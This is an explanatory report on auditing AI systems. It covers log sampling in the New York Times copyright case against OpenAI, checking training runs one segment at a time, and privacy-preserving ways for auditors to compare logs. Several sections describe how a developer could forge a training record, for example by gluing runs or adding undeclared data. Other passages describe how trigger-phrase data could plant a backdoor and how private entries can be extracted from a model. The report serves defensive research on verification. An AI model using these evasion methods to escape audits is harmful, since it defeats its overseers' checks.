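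OpenAI compresses old conversations before storing them. In a court filing, OpenAI (2025) explained that only limited data, such as the date, remain searchable after compression, so finding every conversation that mentions The New York Times would mean decompressing billions of them. The two sides therefore agreed to use a sample. The publishers proposed more than 1.4 billion conversations in May 2025, and OpenAI offered 20 million in June. The publishers asked the court for 120 million but eventually accepted 20 million.

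OpenAI argued for a sample of 20 million logs partly because a larger one would take longer to prepare. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the company estimated about 12 weeks for 20 million logs and about 36 weeks for 120 million. It also cited the computer scientist Taylor Berg-Kirkpatrick, who considered a sample of 20 million statistically valid. The publishers wanted more logs because they hoped to show systematic infringement and changes over time. In a later letter to the court, OpenAI (2025) confirmed that its argument about sample size had also cited *Concord v. Anthropic*, a case with a sample of five million records.

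The publishers themselves had estimated that between 0.001% and 0.006% of conversations were relevant, which gives these expected numbers:

| Sample | Relevant conversations at 0.001% | Relevant conversations at 0.006% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 million | 200 | 1,200 |
| 120 million | 1,200 | 7,200 |
| 1.4 billion | 14,000 | 84,000 |

A random sample of 20 million conversations is enough to estimate the overall rate. Even if only 200 of them were relevant, the estimate would be within about 14% of the true rate. As the earlier table shows, the billions of conversations outside the sample hardly affect this precision.

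The publishers had a better case on changes over time. Their proposed 120 million conversations covered the 24 months from December 2022 to November 2024. If a sample of 20 million over the same period contained 200 relevant conversations, the average would be about eight a month, and chance alone could easily produce three in one month and 14 in another. With 1,200, the average would be about 50 a month, and most months would fall between 36 and 64. Whether 20 million was enough to show a trend therefore depends on whether the low or high end of the publishers' estimate was right.

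Even the smaller sample, with 20 million conversations, was too large for anyone to read. If the conversations averaged 1,000 words, one person reading 250 words a minute would need more than 600 working years, and The Decoder reports that the conversations often exceed 5,000 words. So the two sides also disagreed about who should search the sample.

OpenAI wanted to apply search terms and hand over only the matching conversations, because more than 99.99% of the sample was unrelated to the publishers' claims and contained other people's private matters. The publishers wanted the whole sample. Having all of it lets them correct a search that misses something, which they can't do if they receive only the matches. But it also exposes millions of conversations to find perhaps a few hundred relevant ones.

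Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI in November 2025 to produce all 20 million ChatGPT logs after removing identifying details. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026 and found that Wang had adequately considered privacy, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026).

Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March Wang also ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million logs from before the company introduced a filter to block the reproduction of protected books and articles. Reproduction should be more common in this stratum, so it is good for finding examples, but using it to estimate the rate for the whole period would probably give too high a figure.

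### A sample that lost a tenth of its records

The publishers had selected the nearly 20 million conversations themselves, from a list of basic data that OpenAI supplied. In July 2026 they filed a motion asking the court to penalise OpenAI (News Plaintiffs, 2026). In it, they allege that OpenAI had to replace about 10% of the selected logs because of continued deletions and processing errors. They also allege that OpenAI redacted the logs so heavily that the judge called the sample "unusable", and that it did not tell them about a separate set of 78 million conversations from which it had already removed identifying details.

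OpenAI disputes this. In the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI faces sanctions bid* (2026), a spokesperson called the allegations "blatantly false" and accused The New York Times of trying to invade users' privacy. Moreno (2026) reports in *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL* that the company asked the judge in August to reject the penalties, which could stop it from relying on the sample, and denied violating a preservation order or misrepresenting its ability to search.

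The alleged replacement matters only if the lost conversations differed from the others. Suppose 0.003% of the 18 million surviving conversations, or 540, are relevant. If the two million lost ones had the same rate, the original and new samples both contain about 600 relevant conversations. But people may be more likely to delete certain kinds of conversation. If the lost ones had three times that rate, the original sample contained 720, and the new one understates the total by a sixth. If their rate was lower, the new sample overstates it.

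A larger sample would not fix this, since it would lose records in the same way and could not represent conversations that were never available for selection. News Plaintiffs allege that OpenAI destroyed billions of consumer conversations, including ones that users had deleted, and almost all logs from its API, the service through which other companies' software uses its models. If so, no sample of the surviving ChatGPT conversations could show how often that software reproduced news articles.

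When selected records are missing, auditors should keep them on the list, marked as missing with the reason for each, even if they draw replacements. They can then calculate how much the result would change if the missing records were all harmless, or if they were much worse than the rest. When problems are this rare, the range can be very wide. Two million missing conversations could contain far more relevant ones than the 540 in the other 18 million, so the auditors would need evidence about why the records disappeared before relying on the estimate.

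## Can a training run be checked one segment at a time?

Dividing a training run among auditors loses fewer connections between records than dividing a deployment log, where two agents' related messages may go to different readers. A checkpoint contains everything that earlier training changed in the model, so the next stretch of training depends only on that checkpoint, the next batches of data, the code and settings, and some random numbers. An auditor who has these can repeat one segment, the training between two successive checkpoints, without knowing what came before or after. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) bases a check on this property, and several later proposals build on it. The check tests only whether the declared data and settings turn one checkpoint into the next.

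### Re-running a segment

Suppose a company saves 1,001 checkpoints, numbered 0 to 1,000, so that its run has 1,000 segments. A check could work as follows:

1. Before training, the company publishes hashes of the data, the code, the settings and the random seed. The seed is a number from which the software generates its random choices, including the initial weights and the order of the data.
2. During training, the company publishes the hash of each checkpoint as it saves it.
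3. After training, the auditors draw segments at random.
4. The auditor who draws segment 401 receives checkpoints 400 and 401 and the data between them, and compares everything with the published hashes.
5. She loads checkpoint 400, trains on the declared data in the declared order, and compares her result with checkpoint 401.
6. One auditor also confirms that checkpoint 0 follows from the seed, and another that checkpoint 1,000 is the model now in use.

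The company has to publish the hashes in this order because someone who already has a finished model can easily invent a training history for it. The simplest trick is to name the finished weights as the "random" starting point. If the company starts training from an older model, the auditors need a checked history for that model too.

Auditors of neighbouring segments need to know that they received the same checkpoint where their segments meet. Ana's segment 401 ends with checkpoint 401, and Ben's segment 402 begins with it. If the company gave them versions of checkpoint 401 from different runs, both re-runs could succeed even though no single run connects checkpoint 400 to checkpoint 402. Ana and Ben can rule this out by comparing the hashes of the files they received. The result of Ana's re-run should not be used for this comparison, because it will usually differ slightly from Ben's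 file. The hash should also cover the optimiser state, since the next segment depends on it as much as on the weights. If nobody drew segment 402, Ana can still compare her file with the published list, which has only one entry for checkpoint 401.

Dividing a run this way protects the data better than the model. One of 1,000 segments uses about a thousandth of the data, but every auditor receives two complete checkpoints, and a late checkpoint is almost the finished model. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, therefore suggests re-running segments on a "trusted cluster", a group of chips that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The company would give the auditor only hashes beforehand and load the real files inside the cluster. The auditor would learn whether the tests succeeded without seeing the files.

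### How many segments to re-run

The sampling formula used for transcripts also applies to training segments. If 10 of the 1,000 segments are false, auditors who re-run 258 at random have a 95% chance of finding at least one. If only one is false, they need to re-run 950 for the same chance.

Re-running a segment takes as much computing as the original training of that segment, so re-running 258 segments takes about a quarter of the computing used for the whole run. Suppose the company trained on 10,000 chips for 100 days, and each segment took 2.4 hours. If the model fits on 100 chips, an auditor with that many would need ten days for one segment and about seven years for 258. Ten such auditors could finish in eight and a half months, because none has to wait for another's result.

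A dishonest company may need only one false segment. It could train one model on the declared data up to checkpoint 400, secretly train another on forbidden data, present a checkpoint of the second model as checkpoint 401, and continue honestly from there. This trick is known as gluing. Every segment would pass a re-run except the one between checkpoints 400 and 401. Random checks alone are a poor defence because they could easily miss that segment, so researchers have looked for tests that take less compute than a re-run and can be applied to every segment.

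### Proof-of-learning and its weaknesses

Jia and colleagues designed a scheme to settle disputes over who owns a model. Someone who stole the finished weights would not have the intermediate checkpoints, so a person who can produce them probably did the training. The trainer records the weights at regular intervals, the examples in each batch, a signature of those examples, and the training settings. The trainer encrypts this record for the verifier, signs it, and can have it timestamped.

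The verifier re-runs only the few segments in each pass over the data where the weights changed most. Honest training usually changes the weights in small steps, while a forger who joins unrelated checkpoints has to make a large jump somewhere. Jia and colleagues tested the scheme on two small image-recognition models, ResNet-20 and ResNet-50, and argued that forging a record would take at least as much computing as honest training.

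Zhang and colleagues soon disputed this. Because a re-run never matches exactly, the verifier has to accept any result within some distance of the declared checkpoint. Suppose that distance is 0.1. A forger can invent a series of checkpoints only 0.05 apart and alter the training data so that training on it hardly changes the weights. The verifier's re-run then ends close to where it started, within 0.1 of the next checkpoint, so the forged segment passes.

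Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, found that this attack works only if the forger can choose how far apart the checkpoints are. With shorter segments, the verifier can set a stricter limit. But they also built attacks that worked under different settings with a fraction of the computation the earlier attacks needed. They showed that a forger can exploit the rule about large changes to steer the verifier towards segments the forger chooses. They concluded that nobody can prove such a check secure without a better theory of how training behaves.

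Even if nobody is cheating, a passed check shows only that the declared checkpoint is a plausible result of the declared training, not that it is the actual result. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) points out that many different sets of weights may lie within the accepted distance.

### From ownership to rules about training

Shavit applied the idea to enforcing government rules on large training runs. This is harder than settling ownership, because a developer who has broken a rule has the real checkpoints and may be willing to use more computing power on a forgery than on the original run.

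Shavit's proposal adds evidence from the chips. At random moments, software built into each chip would hash the part of the model in its memory and store the hash where the company can't change it. Inspectors would later examine a random sample of chips, ask the company for a training record that explains each hash, and re-run parts of that record to check whether it was genuine. Shavit estimated that, with ten million AI chips in the world, inspectors would have to examine about 232,000 a year for a 90% chance of catching a forbidden run of around 10²⁵ operations within 30 days of its end. If each inspector examined 1,000 chips a year, that would take about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

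The plan depends on security features that many chips already sold don't have, and on a registry of who owns each chip. It also needs a reliable way to recognise a forged training record, which Shavit left as an open problem. He thought the inspectors had one advantage, because they can keep some of their tests secret and the company has to commit to its record before it knows what they will look for.

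Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, proposed tests for such forgeries. Their first measure stops the company from choosing the seed. The company hashes every item of training data, joins the hashes with a random number of its own, and hashes the result to get the seed. Changing one character in one document changes the initial weights and the data order, so a company that trained on forbidden data can't easily find an innocent dataset that would have led to the same checkpoints.

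Their second measure uses the fact that a model briefly does better on text it has just trained on:

Memorisation = average error on held-out text − error on the training text

Held-out text is text that the company set aside from training. Suppose the model's average error on it is 3.2 at both checkpoint 400 and checkpoint 401, while its error on the documents from segment 401 falls from 3.2 to 3.0. Memorisation, the gap between the two errors, rises from 0 to 0.2, which suggests that the model trained on those documents in that segment. The auditor only has to run the model on a sample of the data, which takes much less compute than repeating the training.

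In their main experiments, they trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, for 18,000 steps and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. They then simulated several kinds of cheating:

| Trick | What gives it away |
|---|---|
| Gluing two runs together | A jump in the weights, and no memory of earlier segments' data |
| Inventing checkpoints between two real ones | No memory of the data declared for them |
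| Skipping some of the declared data | Too many documents that the model shows no sign of having seen |
| Training on extra, undeclared data | An unusually large change in the weights, confirmed by a re-run |

To test for gluing, each auditor needs a little data from the preceding segments as well as their own. The auditor of segment 401, for example, uses samples from earlier segments to check whether the model remembers them.

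Memorisation tests can't reveal undeclared data, because an auditor can't test documents she doesn't know about. In the experiments, undeclared text equal to half of a segment's data, or undeclared code equal to 5% of it, changed the weights in a suspicious way. But Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a modest addition in a few segments would go unnoticed, and that this may be enough to plant a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers).

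They report that the new tests use 1.3% as much computing as training when auditors sample 1% of the data, and that the combined methods catch all the practical attacks published by then. The 1.3% excludes re-runs, which auditors still need to confirm a suspicion. The memory effect was stronger in larger models, up to the largest they examined, which had one billion parameters, but weaker near the end of training.

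### Why two machines get different answers

Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order of an addition can change the sum. If a machine that keeps only three digits adds 0.004 to 1.00, it gets 1.004 and rounds to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 has no effect either. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and 1.00 + 0.008 rounds to 1.01. GPUs, the chips that do most AI training, divide each sum among thousands of parallel calculations, and different GPU models divide it differently.

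These differences grow with each training step. When Jia and colleagues repeated one step at a time, the largest error was about 0.1% of the distance between two independently trained models. When they repeated the whole training of ResNet-20 from the same initial weights, with the same data in the same order, the error was about 96% of that distance. Even an auditor able to repeat a whole run should therefore repeat and compare it one segment at a time, starting each segment from the company's checkpoint.

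One response is to tolerate small differences. Choi and colleagues measure them relative to how far the weights moved:

Error = distance between the two results ÷ average distance from the starting checkpoint

If the declared checkpoint and the re-run are each 10 units from the start and 0.2 units apart, the error is 2%. This measure also exposes the forger whose checkpoints are 0.05 apart, because if the re-run doesn't move at all, the error is 0.05 ÷ 0.025, or 200%. The auditors still have to choose a limit for the error, and a stricter limit produces more false alarms.

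The other response is to make the machines agree exactly. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) does this by calculating with extra digits and then rounding, which usually removes the differences. Occasionally two machines get results on either side of a rounding boundary, such as 2.4999 and 2.5001, and round them to 2 and 3. The company therefore records which way it rounded each result that was close to a boundary, and the auditor copies that decision if her machine would have rounded the other way.

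With this method, three types of NVIDIA GPU produced identical weights when training ResNet-50 (23 million parameters) and fine-tuning GPT-2 (117 million). Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and auditing took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. The auditor had to correct only 20–25 values per step, but the company can't predict which ones, so it has to record far more.

For GPT-2, the record took up about 18 megabytes per step, but each step processed only 512 tokens, compared with 491,520 in the experiments by Choi and colleagues. If the record grows in proportion to the number of tokens, it would take up about 17 gigabytes per step, or roughly 300 terabytes for their 18,000 steps, even for this small model.

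*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) avoids such records by making every machine add numbers in the same order. The fixed order prevents the GPU from dividing the work in the fastest way. Training a one-billion-parameter Llama model took 67% longer on an A100, a data-centre GPU, and 374% longer on an older and smaller GPU. Fine-tuning an eight-billion-parameter Llama model took 126% longer.

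Neither method is ready for the largest runs. Both research teams leave training across several GPUs to future work, but large developers use thousands. Arun and colleagues' software also supports only 32-bit numbers, while developers often train with shorter ones to save time and memory.

### Finding the first step that differs

Exact agreement also makes disputes easier to settle. Suppose a company and an auditor train the same model from the same starting point, save 1,000 checkpoints each, and end up with different weights. Once one checkpoint differs, all the later ones probably will too, so the final mismatch doesn't show who made the mistake. They need to find the last checkpoint on which they agree.

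Two parties who disagree about a training run can use bisection to find where their records first differ. If the run has 1,000 checkpoints, they start by comparing their hashes for checkpoint 500. If the hashes match, the first difference comes later, and they try checkpoint 750. If not, it comes earlier, and they try 250. Each comparison halves the range, so ten are enough. A judge then has to re-run only the segment after the last matching checkpoint.

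Srivastava and colleagues designed their version for customers who pay another company to train a model. An auditor repeats the whole training, and both sides arrange the hashes of their checkpoints in a Merkle tree to speed up the search. A company that refuses to reveal a hash in time fails the audit. The auditor is also accountable, because an accusation must identify a segment that a judge can re-run.

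In a scheme by Arun and colleagues, a customer gives the same training job to two or more companies and gets the correct result if at least one of them is honest. If their results differ, the companies send up to about 100 hashes per round to find the disputed step, rather than halving the range each time. For a run of 100,000 steps, 100 checkpoints narrow the dispute to 1,000 steps. Repeating those steps with 100 new checkpoints narrows it to ten, and a third round finds the step. The companies repeat about 1% of the training in total, but storing the first 100 checkpoints takes a few terabytes for a model with eight billion parameters. With 20 checkpoints per round, they need a few hundred gigabytes of storage but repeat just over 5% of the training.

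A single step of a large model is still a lot of work for a referee with an ordinary computer. The companies therefore list every operation within the disputed step, along with hashes of its inputs and outputs, and find the first entry where their lists differ. If they disagree about which operation comes next, the referee checks the model's specification. If they disagree about an input, the referee traces the hash back to where the input came from. The referee has to run an operation only if they agree on its inputs but disagree on its output, and then runs only that one. Arun and colleagues estimate that this takes about a hundredth of the computing and communication of re-running the step.

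Both schemes require someone to repeat the whole run, which at least doubles its cost. No auditor is likely to do that for one of the largest models, but bisection could still help within a segment. If Ana's re-run of segment 401 fails and the company blames her machines, the two can compare hashes for the 100 steps in the segment. Seven comparisons would find the first step where the hashes differ, and a third party could repeat that step. This works only if correctly run machines produce exactly the same results. If the results are only close, the hashes will differ from the first step on, even if nobody has cheated.

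### What a matching segment leaves open

Re-running declared segments can't reveal undeclared runs, which auditors have to look for in outside records, such as those of chips and power use.

A segment can also match when the training was harmful. Suppose a company declares a dataset with 10,000 documents that teach a model to write insecure code whenever it sees a certain phrase, and every segment contains ten of them. Every re-run will match, because the company did what it declared. Someone still has to examine the data, and ten strange documents among the millions in one segment may look like an accident. The pattern is much clearer to someone who compares documents across segments.

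The auditor's hardware also limits what she can check. Choi and colleagues require machines that can reproduce a segment closely, though not digit for digit. An auditor with fewer or different chips may have to divide the calculations differently, which adds to the rounding differences. If she allows for this by accepting larger differences, a forged segment can also differ more and still pass.

Choi and colleagues suggest that the auditor could instead ask the company to rerun a chosen segment on its own machines and save checkpoints more often. She could pick one of the shorter segments between the new checkpoints and repeat the request until a segment is short enough for her to check. She would then need less computing power, although running even one step of a trillion-parameter model would still take many chips. She would also depend on the company's new checkpoints, so she should draw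 the next segment only after the company has published their hashes.

### Cryptographic proofs

A cryptographic proof of training could avoid most of this work. The company would provide a short mathematical proof that it had carried out the declared calculation, and any auditor could check the proof without repeating the training. With a zero-knowledge proof, the auditor would not need to see the data or the weights.

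Creating such proofs is extremely slow. In 2023 researchers could produce them for logistic regression, a much simpler method than a neural network. In 2024 Abbaszadeh and colleagues proved one training step of a simplified image-recognition network with 10 million parameters, using a batch of 16 images. According to Srivastava and colleagues, this proof took 22 minutes, compared with six seconds for training and auditing by their own method. Arun and colleagues estimate that the proof took about 15 minutes. At 22 minutes a step, proving 100,000 steps one after another would take more than four years.

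| Approach | Largest model tested | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Memorisation tests (Choi and colleagues) | 1 billion parameters, with simulated cheating on 124 million | 1.3% of training, plus any re-runs |
| Recorded rounding (Srivastava and colleagues) | 117 million parameters | 20–40% more time to train, 30–70% more to audit |
| Fixed order of addition (Arun and colleagues) | 8 billion parameters, fine-tuning only | 126% more time |
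| Cryptographic proof (Abbaszadeh and colleagues) | 10 million parameters | About 15 or 22 minutes per step |

In early 2025, Arun and colleagues estimated that even the best proof techniques take at least 10,000 times as much computation as the calculation being proved. Proofs may have become more efficient since then, but even a thousandfold improvement would leave a proof needing at least ten times as much computation as the training run. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues still called for research and pilot audits to make their two highest levels of assurance feasible.

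Some chips can instead certify which program they ran. Certification is much faster than a mathematical proof, but Srivastava and colleagues warn that it slows training and that customers lose all security guarantees if an attacker extracts the secret key from even one GPU.

### Checking replies, and training on the model's own attempts

Auditors can use similar methods to check inference, which means running a finished model to produce replies. If a deployment log records that a certain version of a model produced a reply, an auditor can load that version, give it the same input and random seed, and see whether it produces the same words. This is easier than checking training because one reply needs far less computation than a training segment, and auditors can check each reply separately.

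Small numerical differences can also change a model's reply. If two words are almost equally likely, one machine may choose the first and another the second, and the rest of the reply may then differ. The fixed-order software of Arun and colleagues prevents this, but makes the eight-billion-parameter Llama model take about twice as long to run. Without such software, an auditor can feed the recorded reply to the model and check whether each word was a likely choice, which gives weaker evidence. Cryptographic proofs are slow for inference as well. Arun and colleagues cite a 2024 system, zkLLM, that took more than a minute to prove a single pass through a 125-million-parameter network.

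Reinforcement learning also requires checks on inference, because the model produces its own training data during the run by attempting tasks, and training reinforces the attempts that score well. The company therefore can't publish a hash of the data beforehand or derive the seed from it. Shavit saw no obvious way to extend advance commitments to this kind of training, and Choi and colleagues say their protocol doesn't apply to it.

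The company could still publish a hash of each batch of attempts and scores before training on it. An auditor could then recompute the weight updates from the recorded attempts. But she would also have to check that the model at that checkpoint produced those attempts, that the scores were right, and that the tools returned the recorded results.

Tools can also carry information from one segment to another, as the shared repository did when OpenAI's agents left notes there during training. An auditor who loaded the right checkpoint but gave the agents an empty repository would probably see different attempts, because the agents would have no notes to read. In training like this, the checkpoint doesn't contain everything that earlier segments changed, so the company would have to save the repository's contents along with the weights.

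## How can auditors compare their parts without pooling the logs?

To find one person behind accounts at two companies, or two agents working together, auditors need records from two parts of the logs. But the records are often in separate parts because neither auditor may see both. The auditors can exchange disguised or condensed versions of their records, or have a computer that neither of them controls make the comparison:

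| Method | What it reveals | Who learns it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudonyms made with a secret key | Which records have the same identifier | Anyone who receives the pseudonyms | Someone has to guard the key |
| Private set intersection | The entries on both lists, or only their number | One auditor or both | A little computing, and strict limits on repeated use |
| Approved queries in a secured environment | The answers that the data's owners allow | The auditor who asked | Code review, legal work and trust in the environment |
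| Summaries and statistics | Whatever their writer includes | The auditor who receives them | Lost details |

### Why plain hashes fail

Suppose Ana audits one AI company and Ben audits another. Each has a list of a million accounts, and they want to find the customers on both lists without revealing any other customers. They could match the accounts by email address.

Ana could send Ben the SHA-256 hash of every address on her list, and Ben could hash his own list and look for matches. Hashes can't be reversed, but email addresses are easy to guess. Ben could collect addresses from marketing lists and old data breaches, hash them all, and compare the results with Ana's. According to *Multi-party Private Set Operations with an External Decider* (2021), an ordinary Intel processor needs about one second to calculate a million hashes of a slightly more complicated kind. At that speed, Ben could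 test a billion addresses in about 17 minutes. Each match would reveal someone on Ana's list, even if that person has no account at the company Ben audits.

Adding a random string before hashing protects a short record in a log, but it doesn't help here. If Ana and Ben use different strings, the same address gives them different hashes, so they find no matches. If they use the same string, Ben can add it to his guesses before hashing them.

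### Pseudonyms from a secret key

A keyed hash includes a secret key in the calculation, so nobody without the key can test guesses. Before the auditors receive the logs, the two companies could have an outside keyholder replace every email address with its keyed hash. Ana and Ben would then see codes instead of addresses and could compare their codes openly.

Sharing records under keyed codes takes little computation, and it lets the auditors follow a customer through both logs rather than only learn that the customer is in both. However, it reveals more than the other methods. If Ana shares a customer's records under a code, Ben may recognise the customer from the text of a conversation. Anyone who obtains the key can unmask all the codes by guessing, so the companies shouldn't hold it. If the auditors keep one key for years, they can build up long histories of people, but if they change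 it for each audit, they can't compare this year's accounts with last year's.

The keyholder also has to put all addresses in the same format before hashing them. "Kim@Example.com" and "kim@example.com" reach the same inbox but have completely different hashes.

### A private intersection by hand

Private set intersection lets two parties find the entries their lists share without showing each other the rest. In one method, each party disguises both lists with its own secret number. An entry that both parties have disguised looks the same whichever of them went first.

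In a small example, Ana has Kim and Lee on her list, and Ben has Kim and Sam. Kim's address hashes to 13, Lee's to 41 and Sam's to 67. Ana raises each of her hashes to the power of her secret number, 3, and Ben raises each of his to the power of his secret number, 9. As in the earlier Merkle tree calculation, we keep only the last two digits of every result.

| Entry | Hash | After the first disguise | After the second disguise |
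|---|---|---|---|
| Kim, on Ana's list | 13 | 97 (Ana) | 17 (Ben) |
| Lee, on Ana's list | 41 | 21 (Ana) | 81 (Ben) |
| Kim, on Ben's list | 13 | 73 (Ben) | 17 (Ana) |
| Sam, on Ben's list | 67 | 47 (Ben) | 23 (Ana) |

Ana sends Ben 97 and 21, and he returns 17 and 81 in the same order. He also sends her 73 and 47, which she turns into 17 and 23. Both pairs contain 17, and Ana can tell from the order of Ben's replies that it stands for Kim, so she knows that Kim is on both lists. She also learns that Ben has one other customer, but not who it is. If Ben shuffles his replies, she learns that the lists have one customer in common, but not which one.

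Ben can't work out Ana's list by guessing, as he could with plain hashes. He can calculate that Lee's hash is 41, but he doesn't know which power Ana raised it to to get her disguised number. With two-digit numbers he could try every power, so real systems use numbers far too large for that.

Newer methods use different mathematics and are fast. *Blazing Fast PSI from Improved OKVS and Subfield VOLE* (2022) reports comparing two lists of about a million entries in 0.37 seconds. The two sides exchange 187 bits per entry, or about 25 megabytes, which is less than Ana would need to send her list as plain SHA-256 hashes. Comparing many short lists is also practical. *Controlled Data Sharing for Collaborative Predictive Blacklisting* (2015) estimated that an organisation could compare a 200-entry list of attackers with each of 99 other organisations in less than a minute. These timings come from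 cryptographic experiments rather than AI audits, but the calculation is the same for account lists.

In the design with an external decider, a separate party decrypts the result, so the auditors comparing their parts do not have to learn it. The lead auditor, who coordinates the others, could be that party and then decide who needs to know about the shared accounts.

### What the match can miss or give away

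An intersection finds only matches on the identifiers the auditors chose. If Kim uses a different email address at each company, the comparison will miss her. The auditors could run it again with payment cards, phone numbers and internet addresses. Anthropic used shared payment methods and similar evidence to connect fraudulent accounts. But each additional identifier reveals more information, and some produce false matches, because thousands of innocent students may share their university's internet address.

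Repeated comparisons can also reveal a list that one comparison would protect. *AnonPSI* (Jiang, Du and Yan, 2023) studied this for methods that return only the number of shared entries. In one example, an attacker wants to know which of eight people are on the other party's list. He submits all eight and learns that three are on it. He then submits two of them. There is a 46% chance that the answer is zero or two, in which case he knows the status of both. Further runs would identify more of the eight.

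A rule against short lists does not prevent this. Ben could submit 1,000 accounts, including Kim's, and then submit the other 999. If the number of matches falls by one, Kim's account is on Ana's list.

Auditors could limit the number of runs and publish a hash of each list before the first run, so that nobody can change a list between runs. They could also add invented entries to the lists. *The Privacy-preserving Padding Problem* (2021) proposes that both parties draw them at random from a shared pool. Some of the invented entries will match, so the reported overlap will exceed the true one by an unknown amount, which makes one person's presence harder to detect. The padding would matter little if auditors wanted to know whether two companies share roughly 500 suspicious customers or 50,000, but it could hide the difference between none and one.

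Ben could also cheat within a single run by filling his list with guesses. He has to choose the guesses beforehand, which he wouldn't have to do with stolen hashes, and Ana can see that his list is suspiciously long. For each match he wants to investigate, she could ask the lead auditor to use an inclusion proof to check that the account is in his company's log.

### Sending the question to the data

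Auditors often want to ask more than whether two identifiers match. They can instead write a program that answers their question, and have it run where the logs are. OpenMined's *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)* explains how this works with PySyft, open-source software that the nonprofit develops:

1. The log's owner gives the auditor a mock log with the same columns but invented values.
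2. The auditor writes a program and tests it on the mock log.
3. The owner reads the program and either approves it or asks for changes.
4. The approved program runs on the real log, and the auditor receives only its answer.

The guide demonstrates this on a toy log of 100 replies from GPT-2. In its simplest setup, the auditor never sees the real log and has to trust that the owner hasn't replaced it with a cleaner one. If the owner had already published a root hash of the log, the program could first check the log against it, but the auditor would still need evidence that the program had run unchanged.

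The research group EleutherAI tried this method with OpenMined on a private training dataset. An outside evaluator searched more than 200,000 documents for three biological agents, chosen because they are fairly harmless. The searches flagged about 60 documents, and EleutherAI inspected the results before giving the evaluator a summary. The quality of the searches varied:

| Search term | Share of relevant documents found | Share of results that were relevant |
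|---|---|---|
| "subtilis" (a soil bacterium) | 79% | 79% |
| "RSV" (a respiratory virus) | 60% | 11% |
| "influenza" | 57% | 21% |

EleutherAI could calculate these figures because it knew which documents were relevant. Many of the documents the search missed described products and reagents. An evaluator who received only a summary would not have noticed this, so they would not have known how to improve the search. EleutherAI suggests that the data's owner could release a few examples for this purpose.

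### A computer that neither side controls

Ana's company won't run a program on Ben's log, because it would then have the log. Ana and Ben could send both logs to a secure enclave, a protected environment provided by a specially built processor. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory, so even the machine's owner can't read it. It also signs a hash of the enclave's software, using a secret that the manufacturer built into the chip.

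Ana and Ben would first agree on a program that compares the logs. Each would check that the signed hash matches that program, then upload their logs to the enclave over an encrypted connection. The program would release the answer they had agreed to share, and the enclave would shut down. In OpenMined's design, everyone who contributes data can veto any use of it.

Google tested a version of this in 2026, though with a model and test questions instead of logs. AVERI, an AI auditing institute, tested the company's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with questions that the benchmark organisation MLCommons had never given to any model. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) report in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that AVERI couldn't see the model's weights and Google couldn't see the questions. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second test with its own private questions about harmful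 content.

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), a technical report, puts the extra computing at less than 5%. It omits the number of questions and the model's scores, so it is evidence that the arrangement works rather than a finding about the model. Legal agreements and code review took more effort than the computing.

The protection depends on the cloud company and the chip manufacturer not conspiring against a user. In this pilot, Google owned both the model and the cloud, and its services also signed and verified the report on what the enclave was running. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that this required more trust in Google. They also couldn't make all of the model's code available for inspection, because rewriting it with open-source parts would have taken too much work. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Two auditors comparing logs could avoid both problems by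 renting an enclave from a company that neither of them audits and using a short comparison program that contains no trade secrets.

An earlier pilot was much smaller. According to OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, staff from Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute tested an open-source stand-in for Anthropic's own model in 2024. Trask and colleagues report that the model was GPT-2 and the test used five rows of data. The US standards agency NIST is also working with OpenMined on secure evaluations, but its announcement describes aims rather than results. None of these pilots compared two auditors' logs.

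### Matching by meaning

Exact matching can't connect differently worded requests with the same purpose. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) describes a prototype that runs a language model inside an enclave to match text by meaning. For example, one bank's list might include a customer who makes deposits just below $10,000, while another bank's list includes an account that splits deposits to stay under the reporting threshold. The model's output could show that both lists contain the same kind of suspicious pattern without identifying either customer.

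A language model can also repeat what it has read. When the researchers used questions designed to extract private entries, three unprotected models revealed them in 49–100% of cases. Extra training and a second model that checks the answers reduced this to 2–4%. But if each question had a 3% chance of success and the attempts were independent, someone who asked 50 questions would have a 78% chance of succeeding at least once. The limit on repeated queries is therefore just as important here.

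The protected models were moderately accurate, scoring between 0.64 and 0.69 on a scale where 1 means finding exactly the right shared categories. The tests used two to six parties with short lists. Duddu and He also left out side-channel attacks, in which someone works out what an enclave is doing from outside signs such as its timing.

One of those signs is which records the program opens. If it opens only three transcripts to answer a question, the operator of the machine can see which three matter. The prototype prevents this by having the model read every record for every question, which takes two to three seconds per record. At that rate, a single question about the 12,000 transcripts from February would take about six to eleven hours. It would probably take far longer, because the transcripts are longer than the short passages used in the test.

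### Passing on summaries

Auditors can avoid most of this technology by sending each other counts, charts or written summaries. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI systems could summarise information too sensitive to share directly. They present this as a new technique rather than established practice. Ben would need to know which model wrote the summary and what instructions it was given, since the company could tell the model to leave out embarrassing details.

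Even an honest summary leaves out details that nobody thought to ask about. For example, a summary of one of the Hugging Face transcripts might have omitted the agent's name, "PHASEONE", as a meaningless label. Auditors can reduce this risk by attaching a list of unusual names, file paths and times to each summary, and by keeping the original records available for later questions.

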